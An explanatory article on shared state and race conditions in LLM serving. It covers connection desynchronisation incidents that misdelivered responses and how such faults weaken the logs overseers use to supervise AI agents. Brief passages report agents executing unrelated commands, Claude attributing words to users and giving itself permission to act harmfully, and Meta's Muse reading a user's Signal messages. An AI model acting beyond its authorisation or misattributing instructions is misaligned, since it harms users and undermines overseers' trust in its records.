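# Race conditions and shared state in LLM serving: how they affect outputs, logs and the oversight of AI agents

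## How a model server handles many users at once, and what overseers record

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Few people run the larger models on their own machines. Most users send requests to a company that keeps the model loaded on graphics processors (GPUs). This hardware is too expensive to leave idle between one person's requests, so the company runs many customers' requests through the same copy of the model. The serving system is the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's response. A tenant is a customer or organisation that shares a serving system with others.

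Requests from different users share more than processors. They pass over the same network connections, wait in the same queues and occupy neighbouring stretches of the same memory. Data or an object that several requests read or change, such as a cache or a pool of connections, is called shared state. A mistake in handling it can send one user's answer to another or alter what the model produces. Such mistakes threaten privacy and, less obviously, the supervision of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Supervisors seldom watch an agent live. They read records of what it did, and the serving system that produces the agent's behaviour also produces much of that record.

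### From the agent to the model

Suppose an agent fixing a bug in a company's software has just opened a file and needs the model to choose the next step. The agent's program, the client, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the contents of the file. The client already sent most of this text to the model one step earlier. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include the history or point to a stored copy. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that without caching the service would reprocess the full history on every turn. On the client's machine, the agent shares little, except perhaps with other agents of the same company.

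The request usually goes next to a gateway, a server that checks the customer's key, counts usage against a limit and forwards the traffic. Many companies run their own, and firms such as OpenRouter offer one gateway to many model providers. There may also be ordinary network proxies on either side of the gateway. Opening a new encrypted connection for every request takes time, so gateways and proxies keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for successive requests. This is where the agent's traffic first mixes with that of strangers. A gateway can also record where earlier requests went. OpenRouter, for example, sends a customer's later requests to the same provider endpoint so that they can reuse work already cached there.

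If the provider stores conversations, the system next looks up the session, using an identifier in the request to fetch the earlier turns. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic at Alibaba's cloud, where each request in a conversation carries the ID of the previous one. The serving system joins the earlier inputs and outputs to the new message before passing them to the model. Any of a large number of servers must be able to continue any conversation, so all users share the session store, and only the identifiers keep their conversations separate.

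A router then picks the machine. OpenAI keeps cached state on individual machines and routes each request by current load and by a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens, so similar prompts tend to reach the same machine. In vLLM, an open-source serving system, one set of processes receives requests from the web and another set, the engines, schedules the computation. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, every process in the first set connects to every process in the second. Each request goes to the engine with the lowest score, which Gordic's *Inside vLLM* gives as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number running. These load counts are also shared state, because balancing traffic between users requires information about more than one user's requests.

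When the agent's request arrives, the server assigns it a new request ID and converts its text into token numbers. According to *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025), the web-facing process then passes the request to the engine, which runs separately, and a background loop puts it in a queue with other users' requests. From then on, the request ID identifies the agent's prompt among the others.

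### Many requests in one computation

The scheduler takes requests from the queue and runs several of them through the model in a single pass. This is called batching, and it is efficient because a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every pass, whether the pass serves one user or fifty. Early servers handled each batch as a unit, so new requests waited until the longest answer in the current batch was finished. Orca, a 2022 serving system, scheduled one pass at a time instead. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that with this technique, finished requests leave after each pass and new ones take their places, so a new request waits for one pass at most if there is room. Engineers now call this continuous batching.

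Yucesoy and Li give an example in which a single pass generates output for two users while processing part of a third user's prompt. Three requests arrive with prompts of 3, 5 and 12 tokens, and the scheduler has a budget of 10 tokens per pass. The first pass processes all of the first two prompts and 2 tokens of the third. The second pass generates one new token for each of the first two requests and processes 8 more tokens of the third prompt, which uses up the budget. The last 2 prompt tokens are left for a third pass.

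Inside the pass, Gordic explains, the engine lays all the requests end to end as one long sequence. Position numbers and masks, which blank out parts of the calculation, confine each request to its own tokens. The separation between tenants is at this point a matter of correct indexing, with no physical partition behind it. (Batching can also change an output slightly when the indexing is perfect, for reasons of arithmetic that a later section takes up.)

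Each request goes through two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one pass at a time, since each depends on the one before. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the response. It includes the wait in the queue and all of prefill, so a long prompt increases TTFT unless the server can skip processing part of it.

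### The KV cache

It can skip a good deal. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs, computes for every token in every attention layer a pair of vectors, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query vector with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well they match. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them and computes them only once. The store is the KV cache. Its size per token is

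2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. For a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history therefore needs about 33 GB, some two fifths of the memory of an 80 GB card, for one conversation.

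The number of KV heads matters as much as the size of the model. Kwon and colleagues did the same calculation for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters and only 40 layers, and got 800 KB per token. This is well over twice the figure above because OPT stores 5,120 numbers per key, while the 80-layer example stores 1,024. In some newer designs, the formula applies to only some of the layers. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B as a hybrid in which 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing list, so the formula applies only to the other 16.

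Until 2023, servers commonly reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for each request's KV cache, large enough for the longest answer the request might produce. Most answers were far shorter. Kwon and colleagues found that in existing systems only 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved memory held data for actual tokens. They developed PagedAttention, which manages the cache the way operating systems manage memory. The server divides the cache into small, equal blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default in vLLM, and assigns them from a common pool as a request grows. Each request has a block table that records where its blocks are. vLLM, the engine they built on PagedAttention, reached two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency.

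In the 80-layer example, a block takes up about 5 MB, and the agent's 100,000 tokens fill 6,250 blocks scattered among those of other users. The keys and values in a block don't identify the user they belong to. Only a table entry links the block to this agent's context, and when the request ends, the block returns to the pool for the next request, which may be another tenant's. Managing blocks this way saves memory but also creates room for error.

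### Keeping the cache for the next request

The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the second can reuse what the server computed for the first. This is called prefix caching, or often prompt caching by providers. Kwon and colleagues supported a limited form of it, in which the provider reserves blocks for known prefixes, but in their chatbot experiment they discarded the cache between turns because it took up memory that other requests needed. *SGLang* (2023) made reuse automatic. Its server keeps the cache of every finished request in a tree, where requests with a common beginning share a branch, and discards the least recently used ends of branches when memory runs short. Each node has a counter of the running requests that depend on it, and the server may discard the node only when the counter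 is zero.

vLLM gets the same effect with hashes. For each full block it computes a hash from the block's tokens together with the hash of the block before, so that a match on one block implies a match on everything ahead of it. It then looks the hash up in a table common to all requests on that engine. An operator can add a salt, an extra value mixed into the first hash, which restricts reuse to requests that carry the same salt. Gordic reports that prefix caching is on by default. The correctness of the whole arrangement hangs on the identifiers, and there are documented ways for them to go wrong.

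The commercial services all cache shared prefixes because it lowers prices. OpenAI calculates that reading a common prefix for ten requests costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of reading it once, compared with ten times without caching. On its recent models, the prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens, and customers can choose a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of 5 minutes, renewed with each use, and an option of one hour. Customers of Anthropic's ordinary interface choose whether to cache, but in Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, caching is always on.

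OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the caches of different organisations separate, and on some platforms Anthropic also separates the workspaces within an organisation. But a business that builds a chatbot for a million people is a single organisation, so one user's request can reuse a prefix cached from another's unless the business separates its users. OpenAI offers a key for doing this.

Wang and colleagues found that a cache with unlimited space could have supplied 62% of the blocks in a consumer trace and 54% in a business trace, but nearly all of these hits came from the same user's earlier requests. This suggests that users who constantly share a pool of memory rarely reuse each other's cached state, though the evidence covers two weeks on one cluster in late 2024 and early 2025. In the business trace, 99% of cached blocks had no further use after 97 seconds.

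Agents have since lengthened those times. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 traces, several from coding and tool-using agents, and found that a session's state often sits idle while a tool runs or a person thinks, and then becomes useful again. With 100 sessions open at once, paused ones held between 27% and 96% of the memory that belonged to single sessions. To free GPU memory, serving systems increasingly move the KV cache to ordinary memory, solid-state disks and remote storage, and bring it back on demand. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) puts the state of one session at up to tens of gigabytes. It also points out that a block does not change once written, so two requests that only read it cannot corrupt it for each other. The risk is that a request fetches the wrong block, or reads the right location after other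 data has replaced the block, and each further tier of storage adds another lookup and another transfer.

### The way back

Each pass produces at most a few tokens for each request in the batch, and the server must return them to the right users. In the deployment that Gordic describes, with four engines behind one web server, one task collects the output of all four engines into a single queue, and another passes it from the queue to the waiting requests. All users' outputs briefly share this queue, and request IDs are used to sort them. The server converts the tokens back into text and streams it through the proxies and the gateway, over pooled connections, to the client. The agent reads the response, runs the command it contains and repeats the cycle. If a response meant for one request reaches another at any point on this route, it has been misdelivered, and several companies have had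 to announce such an error.

### Race conditions

Many of these faults share a form that isn't specific to AI. Suppose a shop records its stock of lamps in a ledger, which currently reads 10. Two clerks each sell a lamp at about the same time. The first reads 10 and turns away to wrap the parcel. The second reads 10, subtracts one and writes 9. The first comes back, subtracts one from the 10 he remembers and also writes 9. The shop has sold two lamps, but the ledger shows one sale. Both clerks carried out every step correctly, and the ledger would read 8 if either had finished before the other began.

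A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of operations that run at once. Such faults are hard to find because they need a particular coincidence of timing, which may occur once in a million requests and then not again while an engineer is looking. They also tend to raise no alarm, because the wrong value can look valid. The usual fix is to make reading and writing a single indivisible step, or to let only one process access the shared data.

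Serving systems keep many shared records. For example, each shared block of cache memory has a count of the requests using it. If two updates to that count interleaved, one could be lost, and the block could return to the pool while a request still needed it. vLLM keeps a finished request's blocks findable through a hash table until it needs the space, and it must then delete the old entry before writing new data. In each vLLM engine, one process with one main loop schedules requests and manages the cache, which keeps these updates from interleaving. But the loop governs only its own engine. The gateway, the session store, the connection pool and the transfers to outside storage each have their own records, which several programs often update at once.

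Some race conditions are deliberate and harmless because they affect the bill without putting anyone's data at risk. For example, Anthropic makes a cached prefix available only once the first response begins, so it may charge full price for both of two identical prompts sent together. If the second is sent after the first response begins, it costs less.

### Three places to keep a record, and three things to ask of it

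A monitoring record is any stored trace that people use to oversee a model, including prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls and audit entries. For example, a record might read, "14:02, agent 12, for user A: deleted the backup folder." Before acting on it, an investigator needs to know that the request came from agent 12 and not from another agent whose traffic shared a connection with it. This is attribution, which means that a record belongs to the request, user and agent it names. The investigator also needs fidelity, which means that the record shows what the model actually received and produced. Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded. The records would be incomplete if, for example, user A had asked for the deletion at 14:01 and that entry was missing.

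A record can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a system may log a misdelivered answer word for word but file it under the wrong name, so the record has perfect fidelity but false attribution. Completeness is hard to check because a gap in a log looks the same as a period with no activity.

The client is the most convenient place to write a record. It holds the prompt as sent, the response as received, and the tool calls that the agent ran locally, which the provider may know about only from what the agent reports in its next prompt. However, the model does not read exactly what the client sent. OpenAI places a hidden system message ahead of the customer's text. On some older Claude models, Anthropic's service strips earlier reasoning from the conversation when a new user message arrives, so the client's copy contains passages that the model did not receive on that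 turn. The response can also change before it reaches the client. If a customer specifies a phrase at which the answer should stop, vLLM cuts the text there, and the client never receives the phrase that the model produced. All of this is intended behaviour, but it means the client's log does not show exactly what the model read and wrote. The log may also sit on a machine where the agent has permission to edit files, which makes it less reliable as evidence about the agent.

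A gateway provides more independent records. It logs all of an organisation's agents in one format, out of their reach, and can identify the user from the key sent with the request. However, it has to match responses to requests across pooled connections, and a mismatch will produce a false log entry that looks as orderly as the true ones. The gateway also misses anything that does not pass through it, such as a command that an agent runs on its own machine.

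The inference engine is the layer closest to the computation. It handles the exact token numbers that enter and leave the model and can record how much of a prompt came from the cache, which makes it the best of the three vantage points for fidelity. It may be the worst for attribution, because a request ID generated on arrival doesn't identify the sender, and the engine can log a user or an agent only if the layers above pass the name down. The Alibaba traces show what a provider may keep in practice. Each entry has the time, the request's ID and its predecessor's, a user ID, the type of request, the token counts and a salted hash for every four tokens. The entries omit the text because company policy forbade including it. An analyst can tell from such a record that two requests began alike and came from different users, but can't recover what either contained.

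The cache cannot replace the missing text, although the model works from the cached state on a cache hit. OpenAI stores the keys and values, but not the prompt, for at most 24 hours. Anthropic holds them only in memory and deletes them soon after they expire, which takes minutes or an hour. The response reports how many tokens came from the cache, so a client can log a hit, but the count does not identify which stored state was used. An investigator who opens the log the following week has the text the model should have read, but no copy of the cached state it used instead.

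## Responses delivered to the wrong user

The two best-documented misdeliveries in AI services, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Google Cloud in 2025, both began in reused network connections rather than in the model. The underlying fault is older than language models. In HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's protocol that servers still widely use among themselves, a response carries no label that ties it to a request. The receiving program matches responses to requests by their order, which works only while both ends keep the same count. If their counts come to differ by one, the connection is desynchronised, and everyone who uses it afterwards gets the response to an earlier request.

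### How a connection falls out of step

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same service, and a server sends both their requests to another machine over one connection. Ana asks a question, then closes the window before the answer comes. The server stops waiting and returns the connection to the pool for reuse, but it doesn't cancel her question, so the other machine still answers it. The server then sends Ben's question over the same connection. It reads the first answer on the connection, which is Ana's, and passes it to Ben. Ben's own answer arrives a moment later and goes to whoever uses the connection next.

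| Request sent | Answer read | Answer left on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's question 1, then cancelled | none | answer 1 |
| Ben's question 2 | answer 1, meant for Ana | answer 2 |
| Ana's question 3 | answer 2, meant for Ben | answer 3 |
| Ben's question 4 | answer 3, meant for Ana | answer 4 |

The server has answered every request correctly and in order, and the client has read one response for each request that wasn't cancelled, so neither detects an error. If Ana and Ben are the only users on the connection, they keep receiving each other's responses. With thousands of users, each receives the response meant for whoever came just before. This continues until something closes the connection, and a second cancellation before then puts the responses two places behind.

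This is a race condition because Ana's cancellation corrupts the connection only if it comes after her question goes out and before the server has read the answer. For a lookup in a fast data store, that interval may last a millisecond. A model can take a minute or more to stream an answer, so a connection that carries model responses is vulnerable for much longer.

One remedy is to close any connection whose request did not finish, though this requires opening a new one. Another is to use HTTP/2, which numbers each exchange so that the receiver can recognize and discard a late response to a cancelled request. This protects only the parts of the route that use HTTP/2. A request may pass through several proxies, some of which may still use the older version of HTTP to reach the machines behind them.

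### Leftover data that passed for valid

OpenAI published a step-by-step account of such a fault after it took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023. The company cached user information in Redis, an in-memory data store, so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers ran on asyncio, a Python library that lets one process handle many tasks by switching to another whenever one has to wait. They connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library that kept a shared pool of connections. Each connection behaved as two queues, one for requests and one for responses. A task added its request to the request queue, took a response off the response queue and returned the connection to the pool.

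If a task was cancelled after sending its request but before reading the response, the connection went back to the pool with the response still in it. The next task to use that connection, working for another user, read that response instead of its own. This usually caused a server error, and the user had to try again. But sometimes the response happened to match the data type the second task expected, and the server accepted it as valid.

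The flaw did little visible damage until 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI changed its server and inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests. Each connection then had a small chance of returning bad data. Some users saw the titles of another active user's conversations in their own chat history. If both users were active at around the same time, the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible.

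OpenAI later found that the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. To see another subscriber's details, someone had to open the subscription page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. or open a confirmation email sent to the wrong person. OpenAI therefore believed that the number of people whose data was actually seen was extremely low. It said that both kinds of exposure could also have happened before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any instances.

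The error in the shared cache was brief, but the misaddressed emails it produced stayed in the wrong inboxes after engineers had repaired the connection. A wrong subscription page, by contrast, disappears at the next reload.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check matters more than the patch because it would also catch a desynchronisation with another cause. The company searched its logs programmatically to make sure that messages were available only to the right users, and it combined several data sources to identify the users to notify. It also improved its logging to detect the fault and confirm that it had stopped, and enlarged the Redis cluster to make connection errors under extreme load less likely. When OpenAI restored the chat history, a few hours of it were missing.

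This fault affected cached account data, and OpenAI's explanation describes no case in which a model's answer went to the wrong person. Misdelivered answers would be harder to notice in one respect. Most of the leftover data in OpenAI's incident was of a different type from what the server expected, so it caused an error. Model responses are nearly all text in the same standard format, so a type check would not catch an answer meant for someone else.

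### An answer passed to the next request

A fault of that second kind came to light on 23 September 2025 in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for renting out its own and other companies' models. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies mishandled requests with the header "Expect: 100-continue". As a result, connections carrying streamed responses lost synchronization, and a response meant for one request went to a later one.

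The header is meant for large uploads. A client can send its headers first, including this one, and wait briefly for a short interim reply, numbered 100, that means "go ahead". It then sends the rest of the message and receives the real response, so one request gets two replies. A proxy that mistook the interim reply for the real response would leave the real one on the connection for the next user, as in the case of Ana and Ben but without a cancellation. Google has not published the exact error, but the pattern it describes fits this one. The fault was less of a race than OpenAI's because it was triggered by a line of text rather than by unlucky timing, though timing still determined who received the stray response.

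Google's own models, such as Gemini, escaped. The fault affected models from other companies and some that customers had deployed themselves, and Google repaired them on separate schedules:

| Models | Repaired (Pacific time, September 2025) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 26 September, 12:45 a.m. |
| Open models: DeepSeek, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama | 28 September, 2:43 a.m. |
| Mistral and AI21 | 28 September, 11:00 a.m. |
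| Customers' own deployments on public endpoints | 28 September, 7:10 p.m. |

Customers who had deployed a model on a dedicated or private endpoint were not affected, presumably because they did not share the faulty proxies. Google said that it had added tests, monitoring and alerts to catch any recurrence, and that customers did not need to do anything. In its bulletin of 21 October, Google described a "limited amount" of misrouted responses but did not say how many there were or when the misrouting began.

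Tenable's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025), a security firm's page on the fault's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists severity scores from several versions of the standard rating system. The version 3 score is 9.1 out of 10 (critical), based on high damage to both confidentiality and integrity. The version 4 score is 6.9 (medium), based on low damage to confidentiality and none to integrity, meaning that nobody's data was altered. The version 4 integrity rating is hard to defend, because a person who asks one question and receives the answer to another has received the wrong data. For an agent that acts on whatever it receives, this may be worse than the loss of privacy.

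Google's bulletin gives no figures for the misrouting, but GitHub, which bought some of the Claude access for its coding assistant, Copilot, from Google Cloud, has provided one. In an email to affected users, which one of them posted online, GitHub said that approximately 0.00092% of the responses Google Cloud served to Copilot from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 between 10 August and 23 September 2025 were misrouted, or about one in 109,000. GitHub did not explain in the email how it identified the misrouted responses, so outsiders cannot check the figure. There is also no reason to expect the same rate at Google's other customers, whose software may have sent the header that caused the problem more or less often.

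Users noticed the fault before any alarm went off. On 23 September, several told GitHub that they had received answers that did not match their questions. GitHub learned of this at 19:45 UTC, reported its findings to Google at 21:00 and had switched off all of Copilot's traffic to Google Cloud by 21:37. By GitHub's dating, the fault had then been running for six weeks. It affected one response in 109,000, so most users would never have encountered it, and those who did may have just asked again.

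GitHub could tell the senders of the affected prompts when they had sent them, from which client program and under which request ID. It could not tell them who had received the responses, because it does not log model responses. It does not log prompts either. This policy normally protects users, but here it kept GitHub from identifying the recipients. It also could not have prevented the misdelivery, which happened in transit and did not depend on stored responses.

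The email does not mention agent sessions or tool calls. Copilot already had an agent mode by then, so it is unclear whether any agent received instructions meant for another. A customer who kept logs could use the request ID to find out what kind of session the missing response belonged to, but only the recipient could see what effect it had. GitHub judged that a malicious actor could not have triggered the fault or controlled its outcome. On ordinary websites, attackers have long caused desynchronisation deliberately, a technique called request smuggling.

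GitHub's public status page, *Incident with Copilot* (2025), does not mention responses reaching the wrong users. It describes degraded availability for the two Claude models from 20:06 UTC on 23 September, after Copilot stopped routing requests to "an upstream provider that was experiencing issues". During the incident, 7.83% of requests to Sonnet 3.7 and 0.46% of requests to Sonnet 4 failed. The visible disruption came from stopping this traffic as a precaution. GitHub announced in an update at 00:26 UTC on 24 September that the provider's issues were over, more than two days before Google repaired the Claude models. GitHub did not send traffic back to Google Cloud until 29 September.

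Anthropic had a "misrouting" of its own in the same weeks, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that some requests went to servers configured for prompts of a different length. The answers still went to the people who had asked. A second fault, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English prompts. These characters came from an error in processing the user's own request, although a user could reasonably have suspected that they came from somebody else's conversation.

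### Reports that no company has confirmed

Several times in 2026, users have reported receiving what looked like other people's data. No company has confirmed a leak in any of the cases that follow.

The reports that drew the most alarm came during an outage of Claude on 5 June 2026. Developers wrote on social media that Anthropic's API had returned answers to prompts they had not sent. 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), a Chinese article published two days later, describes a screenshot from a user who found an unfamiliar task in progress, an explanatory article about sport in Colombia. A prominent X user said they had checked repeatedly and ruled out an error in their own code, and thought it looked like a failure to isolate tenants from one another.

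Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors on many Claude models". Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), which copies status page updates, lists the chat site, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork as affected. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, which draws on Anthropic's report, the outage began at 15:08 UTC, Opus 4.6 recovered first, at 15:25, and all five affected models were working again by 18:27. Anthropic did not mention exposed data in that report. When the Chinese article appeared, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied the rumour, and it seems to have made no public statement on it since.

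cside's *AI API security* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells monitoring for web pages, argued on the day that the reports looked like a leak between tenants and resembled OpenAI's fault of 2023. It also said plainly that nobody had confirmed this. The resemblance lies in the symptom, since Anthropic has published no cause. An outage does make a leak somewhat more likely, because users of a failing service cancel and retry, and cancellations were what set off the fault at OpenAI. But a failing service can produce garbage in other ways, and once a screenshot is circulating, people report oddities that they would have ignored a week earlier. Nor do the articles add up to independent evidence. The Chinese one leans on cside, and both depend on the same kind of posts.

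The official wording, "elevated errors", could describe either a leak, as the entry on GitHub's status page shows, or an ordinary outage, so it doesn't support either side.

### Why a screenshot cannot settle it

A screenshot shows what text reached a user, but not where the text came from. Models have learned from huge quantities of code, logs and conversations, and can readily generate a folder with a person's name on it, a believable error message or text that looks like part of someone else's homework. Some of these details may be accurate, because models memorise parts of their training data. So a real project name in an answer does not show that the project's owner was using the service that day.

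A model can invent a reply that seems meant for another user. Engineers and vendors call this hallucination, though the word more often refers to a plausible false answer, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. Users tend to object that a reply on an entirely different subject must be something else, but a model can produce one if it never receives the user's prompt. A chat model that receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no text after it, will write a plausible user request, and researchers have used this to generate training data. So a fault that lost a user's prompt on the way to the model could produce what looks like another user's conversation, even if no other user's data was involved.

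It helps to set the matter out as odds. Let *m* be the rate at which a service misdelivers responses and *h* the rate at which its model produces unrelated material by itself. For a strange response with text *t*,

odds of a leak = (*m* / *h*) × (probability of *t* given a leak / probability of *t* given invention).

For file paths and terminal output, the second factor may be close to 1, because leaked and invented responses both often contain them. The odds then depend mainly on the first factor, but *h*, the rate at which the model invents unrelated content, has no well-established value. If *m* is GitHub's figure of one in 109,000 and the model invents such content once in 10,000 responses, the odds are about 11 to 1 against a leak. If it does so once in a million responses, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of a leak. On a service with no fault that misroutes responses, *m* is zero,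 and every strange response is an invention or has some other cause.

Two disputes on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, illustrate these arguments. In the thread *Cross-session content leakage*, from spring 2026, a Windows user who had asked about a serial port received unrelated Mac file paths, terminal output and error logs. The agent ran some of the commands on the user's machine. Cursor's staff replied that the model had made everything up. They pointed out that each foreign path had produced a "File not found" error, and argued that paths from a real leak would have led to real files.

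This argument does not work. A response meant for another customer's agent would have contained paths valid on that customer's machine, and those paths would also have failed on the user's machine. The error shows that the agent had no access to files from elsewhere, but not whether the text naming them was misdelivered.

Cursor's second argument was better. Its staff traced the request ID through their own systems and found that the session ran on one host, under one user, with no other session mixed in. This makes a mix-up inside Cursor unlikely. But Cursor, like Copilot, can send requests to outside model providers, and the trace as described covers only Cursor's side. In the 2025 case, the swap happened in Google's proxies, and GitHub's own sessions could have worked correctly throughout. Cursor's staff conceded to the user that "a hallucination and a real leak look the same" from the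 outside.

The second dispute, in July, had a much fuller record. The user canardleteer, who described it in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, had told Cursor's agent to start the next wave of work in a Rust project on Linux. The exported log shows the agent searching the right files, running tests and editing code. Then, with no new message from the user, it tried to open a file in a Mac user's home folder, searched for related files, and tried an iCloud archive and a Windows drive. Finally, it wrote a design document in Chinese for a PHP application. Cursor again said that the model had invented the material. When the user objected that it was too specific to be invented, the staff answered, correctly, that models can produce very specific names and coherent projects.

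The order of the tool calls rules out some explanations. The agent had not searched the web, so it had not got the project from a web page. It had not found the project by searching local files either, because the foreign path first appeared in a request from the model to open a file. The path was therefore in a response that the agent received, but the log cannot show whether the model wrote that response for this user or for another.

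A single response meant for another user would have been enough to start the episode. It would have gone back to the model with the rest of the history, and the model would have continued the half-finished Chinese project as its own work. However, the output included both Mac and Windows file paths, and one user's session is unlikely to have involved both. The mixture is easier to explain if the model invented the paths, though responses meant for two different users would also explain it.

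The user also questioned the model in the same session, and it argued that the details were oddly specific for pure invention. That argument is not evidence, because the model had access only to the text of the conversation and not to the connections that delivered it. Cursor's staff eventually filed a ticket to investigate further, and the thread ends without a finding.

The software around a model can also produce "user" messages that no user sent. *Claude mixes up*, a blog post that drew wide attention among programmers, describes sessions in which Claude insisted that the user had said things they had not. The blogger suspected that the harness, the program that assembles the conversation, was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. People noticed the problem mainly when Claude had in effect given itself permission to do something harmful. Someone who finds an unfamiliar "user"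 message in a log should consider this possibility before attributing the message to another tenant.

A response that seems meant for another user may instead be a hallucination. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters article, describes more than two dozen internal posts by Meta's staff about Muse, the agent the company launched in September 2026. Some employees had received messages about childcare they had not asked for or orders they had not placed. One employee, who used Muse for weather and tides when fishing, received two bank balances, exact to the cent, and wrote that he had never discussed banking with it. Meta's spokesman said that many of the messages employees had flagged as mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations. Reuters could not establish whether the data belonged to other people.

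Muse reminded another employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not knowingly let it access. The message was real, and it was her own. Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default, and Reuters reproduced the effect with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. So when an agent produces facts that a user never gave it, it may have found them on the user's own phone. Reuters could test for this because the permission was always present. A race condition appears only under certain timing, so failing to reproduce a suspected leak is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

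Meta also tells users that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that no other user shares. This should keep one user's files away from another's agent. It does less to address the employees' worry, because the agent still has to send requests to a model and receive responses, and both confirmed faults occurred on connections of that general kind.

### Evidence that could

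A request ID can settle whether a response went to the wrong user if the ID travels the whole way with the request. Suppose the server in the earlier example writes an ID into Ana's question and the far end copies it into the answer. When the server reads that answer on Ben's behalf, it finds Ana's ID where Ben's should be, which proves the misdelivery. If the server instead attaches an ID only when it reads an answer, Ana's answer gets Ben's ID and the record shows no error. An ID is therefore useful as evidence only if it was issued before the point where the fault occurred and came back from beyond that point. An investigator needs IDs from both the customer's side and the machine that ran the model, which usually means the provider has to cooperate.

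The other way to confirm a misdelivery is to find the user the answer was meant for. A misdelivered answer, unlike an invented one, belongs to somebody who asked about Colombian sport at that minute and got either no reply or a stranger's. Two customers who can show that each received the answer to the other's question have very strong evidence, and since a desynchronised connection passes answers down a line of users, one such pair should lead to more. The obvious way to search for the user in public is to publish the text, but that makes the leak worse if there was one, and cside withheld the June screenshots for this reason. The provider can search privately if it has kept the records.

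Even a short text could be enough to distinguish leaked data from invented data if it contained details such as the two bank balances that Muse sent to the fisherman. If every amount below $10,000 were equally common, there would be a trillion possible pairs of balances, counted to the cent. Muse has had about ten million downloads. Even if every one of those users had linked two such accounts, the chance that an invented pair would match somebody's real balances would be about 1 in 100,000. Real balances cluster, so the true chance is higher, but a user with exactly those two amounts at those two banks on that day would still be hard to explain as coincidence. Finding no such user would be less conclusive, because Meta's records of what its agents had read might be incomplete. Paul's report does not say whether Meta made this comparison before it attributed many of the messages to hallucination.

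## Session and agent state shared by mistake

A server can mix up two users even when its connections work correctly. While handling a request, it keeps details in memory about who sent the request and what that person may see. A session keeps such details for longer, so that the server can recognise the same person across requests. If requests from two users share one copy of these details, one user can get the other's data or identity.

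### An object meant for one request

Suppose a service handles one request at a time and keeps the current user's name in a global variable, which any part of the program can read and change. This works until the service starts handling several requests at once. Ana's request sets the variable to "Ana" and waits for the database. Meanwhile, Ben's request sets it to "Ben". When Ana's request resumes, it reads the variable to decide whose invoices to fetch, and she gets Ben's.

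Threads are the older way of running requests at once. They share the memory of one process, and the operating system can switch between them at almost any point, even halfway through a line of code. Code that stays correct under such switching is called thread-safe. Asynchronous tasks, like those on OpenAI's servers in 2023, switch only when one of them has to wait. This makes collisions rarer, but a shared variable is safe only until the next wait, and an agent's program waits for the model at every step, sometimes for minutes. Threaded programs often give each thread its own copy of a variable, but asynchronous tasks running on the same thread would still share that copy.

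A safer method is to create a new object for every request and pass it explicitly to the code that needs it. This takes a little more time and memory, so developers of busy servers often reuse objects instead.

### A stranger's cookie

GitHub's *How we found and fixed a rare race condition* (2021) describes the best-documented case. On 2 March 2021, a user of the code-hosting site reported suddenly being logged in as someone else, and a second user reported the same thing a few hours later. Each had received the correct page with the wrong session cookie, the token that a browser sends back to prove who is logged in. The mix-up happened inside a single process, which had handled a request from the cookie's owner shortly before. The engineers had first suspected that a recent load balancer upgrade had desynchronised a connection, but the affected requests had passed through different machines.

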